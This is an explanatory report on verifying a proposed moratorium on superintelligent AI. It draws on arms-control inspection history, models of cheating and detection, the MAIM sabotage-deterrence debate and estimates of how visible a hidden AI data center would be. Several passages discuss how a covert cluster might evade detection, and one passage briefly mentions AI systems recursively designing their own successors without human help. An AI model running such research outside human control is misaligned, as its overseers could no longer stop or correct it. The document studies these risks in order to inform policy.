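Three treaties between Washington and Moscow included regular inspections: the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and START I and New START, which limited long-range weapons. Inspectors visited only declared sites, 10 to 28 times a year depending on the treaty, and mostly counted and measured. They helped confirm that the two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the INF Treaty and had met the final limits of START I in 2001. The United States found Russia in compliance with New START year after year. Inspections under that treaty stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation during its invasion of Ukraine.

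Across these three treaties, Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from national technical means and other intelligence. The accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile, a delay Baker tentatively considers adequate. The missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing, which Russia did not finish for another two years. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, under a fifteenth of the Soviet force before the treaty. A few dozen missiles did not change the balance of power, but a five-year delay in identifying a covert ASI project could be fatal.

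The sensor network built for the nuclear test ban detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But North Korea announced those tests, so they do not show how well the network would detect a hidden one. The best candidate for a hidden test dates from 1979, before the network existed, when an American Vela satellite recorded a flash that looked like a nuclear explosion. The evidence is still mixed, so nobody can confidently count the case as a violation or a false alarm.

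The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for the challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues propose. A country that suspects another can seek clarification through the treaty's Executive Council and, if it still has doubts after 60 days, ask for a special session of all the parties. It can also demand a challenge inspection, which the council can stop only by a three-quarters majority. Under the ASI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could block one alone. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years in force. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 routine inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, but these are cooperative visits to check what a country has declared.

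Governments had occasions to use the procedure. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target.

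Inspectors long suspected that the stockpile Syria declared after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 was incomplete. In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, they found undeclared munitions there, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September they had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. It took a change of government to expose weapons that Assad's officials had kept hidden for about eleven years after Syria joined the convention.

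### How accurate intelligence agencies have been

Inspectors depend heavily on spies, so the accuracy of intelligence matters as much as the inspectors' own record. Political scientist Alexander Bollfrass used archives and newly declassified papers to check Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programs. He compared American, British, East German and several other European agencies, focusing on estimates of West Germany, China, India, Argentina and Pakistan, according to the Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*. In a 2018 article for the political science site Good Authority, he reported that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while agencies in continental Europe were wrong about half the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He considers the false case against Iraq a major exception.

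Deciding whether an estimate was right takes judgment. Bollfrass's later article on India and Argentina, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, included only full assessments that an agency or government body had presented to national leaders, and compared each with what historians now know. Early in 1969, British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India exploded its first nuclear device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but it would have badly misled anyone using it for long-term planning.

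Bollfrass also found that agencies made worse estimates of larger and more complex programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem. Programs that relied heavily on imports were harder to judge too, which surprised him because outsiders should be able to follow the trade. Both findings are bad news for a moratorium, because a big covert AI project running on foreign chips might be easy to notice, but governments could still underestimate how close it was to success. More encouragingly, intelligence tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. Inspectors in declared data centers might similarly help spies find undeclared ones, although countries that accept strict inspections may just be easier to understand.

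Another political scientist, Alexander Montgomery, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of the errors. He examined American intelligence on 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that it had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery blames much of this on analysts following government policy. American warnings about North Korea, for example, grew more ominous as relations worsened. The two studies may disagree partly because Montgomery's result counts each country once, whereas a count of individual estimates gives more weight to countries that analysts assessed often. They also cover different agencies and periods.

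Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) suggests that the period matters a great deal. Miller took 199 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. A judgment counted as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated time, usually ten years, or if they gave it less than even odds and it did not happen. Miller left out 54 others that were too vague to score. Close to 80 percent of the rest were correct, but the percentages in the study's online appendix imply a sharp change after 1958:

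| American judgment | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Country will seek nuclear weapons | 32 judgments, 18 wrong | 51 judgments, 8 wrong |
| Country will not | 11 judgments, 4 wrong | 105 judgments, 13 wrong |

In the 1950s, analysts repeatedly and wrongly expected countries such as Canada, Belgium and Japan to want nuclear weapons. Outcomes they were certain of happened only 43 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in the 1960s. Miller concludes that they learned from their mistakes. By the 1960s they missed more cases than they falsely predicted, by 13 to 8. Bollfrass also found more misses than false predictions, but at a much higher ratio of ten to one. Intelligence agencies that started looking for covert AI projects would again lack experience, and their early warnings might be no better than the nuclear warnings of 1957.

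An agency can also judge a country's intentions correctly and still miss its hidden plant. American analysts correctly concluded that Argentina had little reason to build nuclear weapons, but their assessments did not mention the uranium enrichment plant it was secretly building at Pilcaniyeu, a project that only about a dozen people fully understood. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché asked to visit after seeing satellite images, and that his hosts camouflaged everything before he came. Bollfrass could score the American judgment of Argentina's intentions as accurate. But an ASI moratorium would prohibit large undeclared clusters whatever their owners intended, so an agency that missed one would have failed even if it had judged the country's intentions correctly.

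### Why many alarms would be false

Suspicions of secret biological weapons programs have often been wrong. In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a review of open sources that found 44 countries suspected of having or seeking such programs since 1915. Eighteen probably never had a program, three only considered one, and 23 had or probably had one. The evidence for some of the 23 is thin, so at best about half of the suspicions were correct. The list leaves out any country that nobody suspected, so it can't show what share of all programs outsiders detected.

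A fairly accurate test can produce even more false alarms if few countries cheat. Suppose that 10 of 200 countries, or 5 percent, are secretly violating a ban. A test catches 90 percent of violators, but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the countries that are complying. It would flag 9 violators and 19 innocent countries, so only 9 of the 28 alarms, or 32 percent, would be correct. A second test with the same accuracy, applied to those 28 countries, would change the picture:

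| | Number of countries | Fail first test | Fail both tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the ban | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Complying | 190 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | | 32% | 81% |

Before any test, the odds that a given country is cheating are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A violator is nine times as likely as an innocent country to fail the test, so each independent failure multiplies the odds by nine. The first failure raises them to 9 to 19, and the second raises them to 81 to 19. But requiring two failures lets nearly two of the ten violators escape instead of one. If every country took both tests, acting on a failure in either one would catch 99 percent of violators, but it would also flag 36 innocent countries, and only about 22 percent of the alarms would be correct.

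The improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. Suppose half of the 19 innocent countries that failed the first test had something unusual, such as a large unexplained power supply, that would always make them fail the second test too. About ten innocent countries would then fail both, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 81 to 44 percent. Two intelligence agencies that rely on the same defector or satellite pictures are closer to one test than to two. Something similar happened before the invasion of Iraq, when analysts interpreted several kinds of evidence on the same assumption, that Saddam was hiding weapons.

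The 5 percent figure is an illustration, but it is close to the nuclear record. The seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons inside the NPT are about 4 percent of its roughly 185 members without recognized nuclear weapons. They were not all cheating at once, so the share at any one time was lower. If only 1 percent were cheating, a positive result from a single test would be right about 8 percent of the time. Cheating might be more common under a moratorium because success would be worth more, although fewer countries would have the chips and expertise to try.

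Baker says it is efficient to screen many places with cheap methods and save expensive, reliable ones for the few that look suspicious. Under a moratorium, satellite images and trade records could be used for screening, and a challenge inspection could serve as the reliable test. Judging by the chemical weapons record, governments might never request the inspection. They would then have to either ignore a suspicious screening result or act on it without confirmation, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, acting could include an attack.

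### What the counts leave out

A list of programs that inspectors missed can include only those that somebody found later, but Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs remain completely unknown. First, a government that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, because a secret weapon deters nobody. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. Second, secrets tend to come out when leaders or their interests change, as happened in South Africa and Libya.

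Neither reason applies well to ASI. A government that was ahead might stay silent to avoid an attack or to keep its rivals from catching up. A change of leadership after a project had succeeded would come too late to stop it. A failed project might never appear in the records, because its staff could delete the models and return the chips to ordinary work.

The number of cases is also small, so chance could easily explain why none of the seven countries acquired a bomb while still in the NPT. If each had independently had a 35 percent chance of succeeding, all seven would have failed about one time in twenty. The INF Treaty's record is even weaker evidence, because an unreliable monitoring system could easily catch one violation out of one.

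Even the known cases are hard to score, because the date of discovery is often in dispute. An exile group usually gets the credit for exposing Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, but Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. In 1985, the CIA said it had known about Argentina's enrichment plant since 1981, though its earlier assessments never mentioned the plant. Bollfrass suggests that the Americans may have seen the plant without working out what it was for. Israel identified Syria's reactor in time to bomb it in 2007, but the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, so whether the case counts as a success or a failure of timely detection depends on whose date is used.

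## Theory of cheating, inspection and deterrence

How good detection has to be depends on what a government expects to gain by cheating, so past cases cannot settle the question. A 90 percent chance of getting caught might stop a country from hiding a few missiles, but perhaps not from seeking permanent dominance over its rivals. Simple models of the decision show what chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, although nobody can measure most of the quantities in them.

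### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government that has joined a moratorium is considering a covert program. Let G be its gain if nobody discovers the program in time, C its loss if somebody does, and p the probability of timely detection. Both G and C are relative to what the government would have if it complied. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × C

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which happens when

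p > G / (G + C)

If the gain equals the loss, p must exceed 50 percent. If the gain is nine times the loss, it must exceed 90 percent, and if the gain is 99 times the loss, 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent is harder than it sounds, because inspectors must cut the share of programs they miss from one in ten to one in a hundred.

The formula assumes that detection always brings the penalty. If other governments act on only 80 percent of the programs they detect, the cheater keeps its gain in the other cases, and 0.8 × p must replace p. This product can never exceed 80 percent, so even perfect detection would not deter a government whose gain is nine times its loss. Britain and the United States took more than six months just to protest about Biopreparat, so a potential cheater would have some reason to expect hesitation.

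On the other hand, many covert programs would fail even if inspectors never found them. If a hidden project has a one in ten chance of producing ASI, its average gain is a tenth of the prize. A prize worth 90 times the penalty is then no more tempting than a certain gain of nine times the penalty. Limits on chips and research therefore strengthen deterrence by making success less likely, even if they can't make it impossible.

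A government that expected ASI to give it decisive power would assign G a very high value, while C is limited because a government can't lose more than it has. Sanctions that cost a few percent of national income would be a small loss compared with lasting control of world affairs. The draft moratorium's threat of military action would raise C further.

Fear of a rival can lead a government to cheat, just as ambition can. A government that thinks another country is secretly building ASI compares cheating with domination by that rival, rather than with a safe world in which everyone complies, so its G rises. Good verification therefore deters in two ways, by catching cheats and by reassuring governments that would cheat only out of fear.

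If leaders believe that ASI would kill everyone, themselves included, G is negative and they have no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Most leaders would probably be less certain. Suppose they put the chance of extinction at q, the value of an ASI they control at V, and the loss from extinction at L. Then

G = (1 − q) × V − q × L

With q at 10 percent, G is zero when L is nine times V, so leaders who consider extinction more than nine times as bad as dominance is good would not cheat. With q at 1 percent, they would have to consider it more than 99 times as bad. Persuading governments of the danger can therefore partly replace catching cheaters. But leaders have less reason to comply if they expect a rival to build ASI anyway, because complying would no longer protect them from extinction. They might even think the world would be safer if they built it first.

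This theory treats a government as one person weighing advantages and disadvantages. The Soviet decision to expand biological weapons work apparently owed a lot to a biochemist looking for research money and a general defending his program. People like them can gain a lot from cheating even when their country gains little.

### Short projects and long ones

The chance of detection also depends on how long a project lasts. If inspectors have an independent 30 percent chance of finding it each year, their chance of finding it within *n* years is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

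| Length of project | Chance of detection at 30% a year | Yearly chance needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 90% |
| 2 years | 51% | 68% |
| 5 years | 83% | 37% |
| 10 years | 97% | 21% |

If a covert project has a 30 percent chance of being caught each year, the overall chance reaches 90 percent after about six and a half years. A cheater can therefore improve its odds by working faster as well as by hiding better. Stockpiling chips and recruiting staff before the treaty takes effect would shorten the period in which inspectors could catch it.

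Governments also need time to respond. If they take a year to agree on a response and carry it out, detection must come in the first four years of a five-year project, and the chance of timely detection falls from 83 to 76 percent. For a one-year project, it falls to zero. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who studies AI and strategy, makes this point about training runs in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). He writes that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after its owner has copied the model have "information, not a warning".

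The assumption that years are independent is doubtful. Inspectors who overlook a site one year will often overlook it the next for the same reason, as analysts did when they looked for centrifuges in Iraq and ignored calutrons. Suppose half of covert projects use methods inspectors recognize, with a 60 percent chance of detection each year, and half use methods they never recognize. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 30 percent. But after five years inspectors will have found only 49 percent of the projects, and they will never find more than half.

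The Soviet biological program kept most of its secrets for about eighteen years. If its risk of exposure had been 30 percent each year, independent of other years, the odds against keeping them that long would have been about 600 to 1.

Some kinds of dependence between years would help inspectors. A growing project buys more equipment and employs more people who might talk, and a suspicion from one year can guide the search in the next. The chance of detection might also peak while a project is collecting chips and connecting power, then fall once the hardware is running. Inspectors would therefore do better to estimate the chance of detection at each stage of a project than to rely on a single yearly figure.

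### Access that reassures can also expose secrets

If detection has to be very likely, the obvious step is to give inspectors more access. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most arms control fails over this access. They start by asking why agreements not to arm are rare, when two rivals could save a great deal of money by making one and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect it.

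In their model, one state can secretly arm and the other can monitor it, then respond with sanctions, war or an arms build-up of its own. When the monitoring state relies only on its own intelligence, an agreement can hold if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of one round of secret arming, λ is the chance that the round succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. W is the cheater's expected payoff once armed, V is its expected payoff after the agreement collapses, and δ is the discount applied to the future. S is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. The left side of the formula is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheater loses it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

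The formula adds rewards to the simple condition above. A share of the surplus can deter cheating because a cheater would lose it, so generous benefits can make up for some weakness in detection. The model also supports the point that a ban needs closer monitoring than a high cap. However, two of its assumptions make a moratorium look easier to enforce than it would be. The model assumes that successful arming becomes public at once, but a government might hide a finished ASI. It also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm.

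If intelligence gathering alone is not good enough, the monitored state can let inspectors in, which raises τ. But the inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a war. An agreement needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

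Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, an agreement would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This may not hold for a long moratorium on ASI, because a country that had closed its laboratories and dispersed its researchers would respond more slowly than one that had never stopped. The conclusion would be more likely to hold if the parties kept their ability to attack a violator's hardware, since they could do that without an AI program of their own.

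The historical evidence comes from three rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. After 1991, Iraq most often obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that office because it had hidden Iraq's weapons programs. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials nonetheless took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons.

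Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. The British government refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

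INF Treaty negotiators found a way to limit what inspections revealed. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

These cases support the argument, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and other explanations remain possible. Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Vaynman's later book argues that political change inside countries can make agreements possible by creating uncertainty, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

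On this theory, AI data centers fall somewhere between the easiest and the hardest sites to inspect. Private companies own many of them, and a commercial building in a country with a free press may contain few state secrets. But the same chips might serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who counted the chips and recorded their workloads could learn how much computing power the country could mobilize in a crisis.

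In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept rather than technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

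Opponents of a test ban could also exploit real technical doubts. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, with opponents treating every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that an agreement can't work.

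He mainly argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. AI tools that spot a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking compliance data. Usage reports might reveal over time how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing supply is. Governments would also worry about what future AI could learn from data they hand over today. They would therefore restrict access, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

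Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that inspectors learn only whether the country is complying, and so that the country can check what they collected. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but he says that doing so against a hostile state remains conjecture. He also suggests that the two sides test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, though their work took two decades.

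The INF sensor reduced what inspectors needed to see, so the cycle is not inevitable. Daley was also considering a milder agreement, which would require countries to declare large training runs but let development continue. Under a moratorium, a rival who learned a better training method from an inspection could not legally use it at scale, so the secret would be less useful while the ban lasted. It would still be useful to a covert program, or to everyone if the treaty collapsed. The code reviews in the draft by Scher and colleagues would help detect violations, but they would also reveal new methods to American and Chinese inspectors.

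### A model of the race between hiding and detection

AI could make weapons programs both easier to hide and easier to find. Allison and Herzog modeled how these two effects might play out for nuclear weapons. They score the ability to hide a program at 20 today and the ability to detect one at 50, so the gap (hiding minus detection) is −30. In the model, the hiding score then rises along a smooth curve toward a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in jumps, because governments tend to upgrade their monitoring only after a crisis.

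A formula converts the gap into a probability of detection. As first printed, with the slope they use, it is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × gap))

The sign is wrong. With a gap of −30, this gives about one chance in 163,000, although the detectors are far ahead. A later version reverses the sign and adds a minimum of 10 percent, on the reasoning that monitoring always has some chance of success:

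probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The corrected formula runs in the right direction, matches the proof in the appendix, and fits the published results. In the scenario where hiding improves most slowly, it gives about 0.16 undetected programs in ten years, close to the published 0.17, while the reversed sign gives about 0.29. The mistake therefore seems to be in the printed formula and not in the simulations.

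The slope is a bigger problem. Allison and Herzog say they chose a slope of 0.4 to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions, but at today's gap that slope gives almost 100 percent. A slope of about 0.07 would give 90 percent. They also say the chance of detection is 50 percent when the two sides are level, but the 10 percent minimum raises it to 55 percent.

| Gap (hiding minus detection) | Detection with slope 0.4 | Detection with slope 0.07 |
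|---|---|---|
| −30 (today) | 100% | 90% |
| −10 | 98% | 70% |
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| +10 | 12% | 40% |
| +30 | 10% | 20% |

With the steeper slope, detection is nearly perfect until hiding catches up, and then it drops sharply. The gentler slope produces a gradual decline, with some programs going undetected from the start.

This affects the advice governments might take from the model. Allison and Herzog tested a package of three large, early improvements in detection. In the slowest scenario, the package cut the expected number of undetected programs by 98 percent, from 0.17 to 0.003. If the slope is instead 0.07 before the upgrades and rises by the same proportion afterward, the package cuts that number by only about 70 percent, from roughly 0.18 to 0.05. The investment would still be worthwhile, but it would not come close to eliminating the risk.

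When hiding improves fastest, with its growth rate set to double every seven months, the package barely helps, reducing the expected number of undetected programs in ten years from 0.40 to 0.39. These figures assume that governments attempt one secret program every twenty years, at a constant rate. In another version, more governments try once hiding has a clear lead. The expected number then rises to 1.44 without the package (a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected program) and 0.90 with it (a 59 percent chance). Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world, slowing the spread of the technology or reducing the desire for weapons would achieve more than better detection.

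They present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast. The scores have no physical units, and the probabilities treat attempts as independent, which they admit is unrealistic because one country's program can provoke another's. The fastest scenario is relevant to ASI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it halves about every seven and a half months. Inspectors who improve their methods only after a scandal would probably fall behind, even though a hidden cluster does not become twice as hard to find each time its size halves.

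### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments might also deter an ASI project without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a great power would try to sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it, and that if every power expects this, none has much reason to start one.

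The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, a government would attack before its rival succeeds, rather than in retaliation. It would watch rival projects through espionage and respond to a dangerous one in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down. It might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities.

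*Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a middle course between unrestricted development and a pause, in which ordinary AI development would continue. Its main example of a project worth attacking is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, which discourages a project by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the loss of the project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out that when rivals rely on denial, a country loses its ASI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the earlier formula, C is then only the money and effort wasted on the failed attempt. If success would be worth 99 times that, rivals would need a 99 percent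 chance of finding and stopping the project to deter the attempt.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. The threat would force a determined country to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and might steer it toward less dangerous methods. If it kept going, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They doubt that any government would continue regardless of the cost. These are reasonable arguments that the threat would delay a project, but they don't show that the project would fail.

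In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who later helped draft the moratorium, examined the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the activity that would trigger an attack. A country must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, others must be able to see when it crosses, and both sides must know where the line is. The other four conditions are that attackers are able to act, that they are willing to, that the country's expected harm from crossing outweighs its gain, and that its government cares about costs and benefits.

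He thinks the red line is the weakest part. A country could let AI take over its research gradually, with no single step that clearly justified an attack. General improvements in programming ability also help with AI research, so a company could approach the line without intending to. He warns that once fully automated research began, it might move too fast for anyone to respond. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this unclear line with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an obvious trigger.

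Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to act. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining how devastating, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid, and they would know if they were attacking it. A company that gradually automates its research, however, may never make a decision that it recognizes as crossing a line. If Amodei is right that AI has been accelerating its own development since mid-2025, this gradual process has already begun.

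Other objections concern hidden or dispersed targets. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do lasting damage, because developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy from before the attack. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the strategy games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. He admits that this is a small sample.

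*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because governments would need the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would be deterrence by punishment, with a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a blockade of the chip supply chain could last for months or years. This is a strong reply for the open race they have in mind, but it is less convincing for a covert program under a moratorium, whose managers would choose a smaller site and better security from the start.

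Even in an open race, deterrence would require a delicate balance in security. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that laboratories would need enough security to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer observe and sabotage them. If companies improved their defenses against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rival governments could stop them only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favors deterrence over racing, calls that outcome dangerously unstable.

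Escalation is the third main worry. Rehman and colleagues warn that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance through ASI is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defense. They also say the danger comes from the race itself. Frightened governments would consider attacking even if no one had proposed MAIM, so it is safer to agree on warnings and gradual steps in advance. This argument is stronger than the one about self-defense, because a country under attack would rarely accept that the attacker was defending itself. But clear steps reduce the risk of war only if both sides interpret them in the same way, and covert sabotage is a poor way to send a message because its victim may not know who did it or may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

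Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to chip production or the concentration of chips in data centers, a proposal close to a moratorium. Outsiders could see a violation sooner and would have more time to act, but the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification eventually. They see deterrence as a path toward it, since rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

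A moratorium would also give the threat of sabotage a clearer red line, since any large undeclared cluster would cross it, whatever AI it was running, though governments would still have to find the cluster.

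## Estimates of how visible a hidden AI data center would be

Governments' chances of finding an undeclared cluster would depend mainly on its size. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, and only a few companies can make them, so a very large project would leave evidence in several places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how that evidence weakens as a facility shrinks.

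Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Better algorithms would make all three more expensive, because more groups could break the rules with fewer chips, but they expect only the search for hidden chips to become unworkable. They think facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The draft by Scher and colleagues is more optimistic, singling out clusters below 100 chips as difficult to detect. It would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a limit 625 times smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000.

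### Heat, power and construction

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data center from above. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. It would normally use large water-cooled machinery, often with cooling towers, yet the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A small building with a big building's cooling plant therefore stands out in a satellite picture. At smaller sizes the clue disappears:

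| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Ordinary sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from a test of an image-recognition program by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest it missed used 3.2 megawatts, so the test can't show whether the real boundary is nearer to 3 megawatts or 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that it assumes nobody is hiding the building. They would not rule out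 that a determined effort could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Governments can use satellites today without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to the other country's airspace. None of these images can show what the computers are doing. Banks and video services also need to cool their servers, so a picture can only identify a building worth investigating.

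Scher and colleagues note that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to sites with comparable needs. An analyst would have to distinguish data centers from other such sites, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants. At Tarmiya, inspectors could not tell from the oversized power supply what the plant was for.

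Electricity bills are more informative than power lines. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and the largest draws up to 500 megawatts. A cluster of 100 chips would draw 0.1 megawatts, making it one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

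Utilities already keep these records, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to share them more readily than other intelligence because the records are less sensitive. But a government running a covert program could withhold or falsify its utilities' records. Foreign analysts would then have to rely on satellites and spies.

Construction could give the earliest warning, as it did at Fordow. The research group Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to catalog large AI data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalog covers sites that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would find a bigger share. But a new data center can look much like a warehouse until its cooling and power equipment arrives, and a secret program would not publish its permits.

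Analysts could also flag suspicious buildings faster than inspectors could visit them. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year, so if analysts flagged 200 buildings in one country, inspectors would need ten years to visit them all.

### Chip factories, sales records and staff

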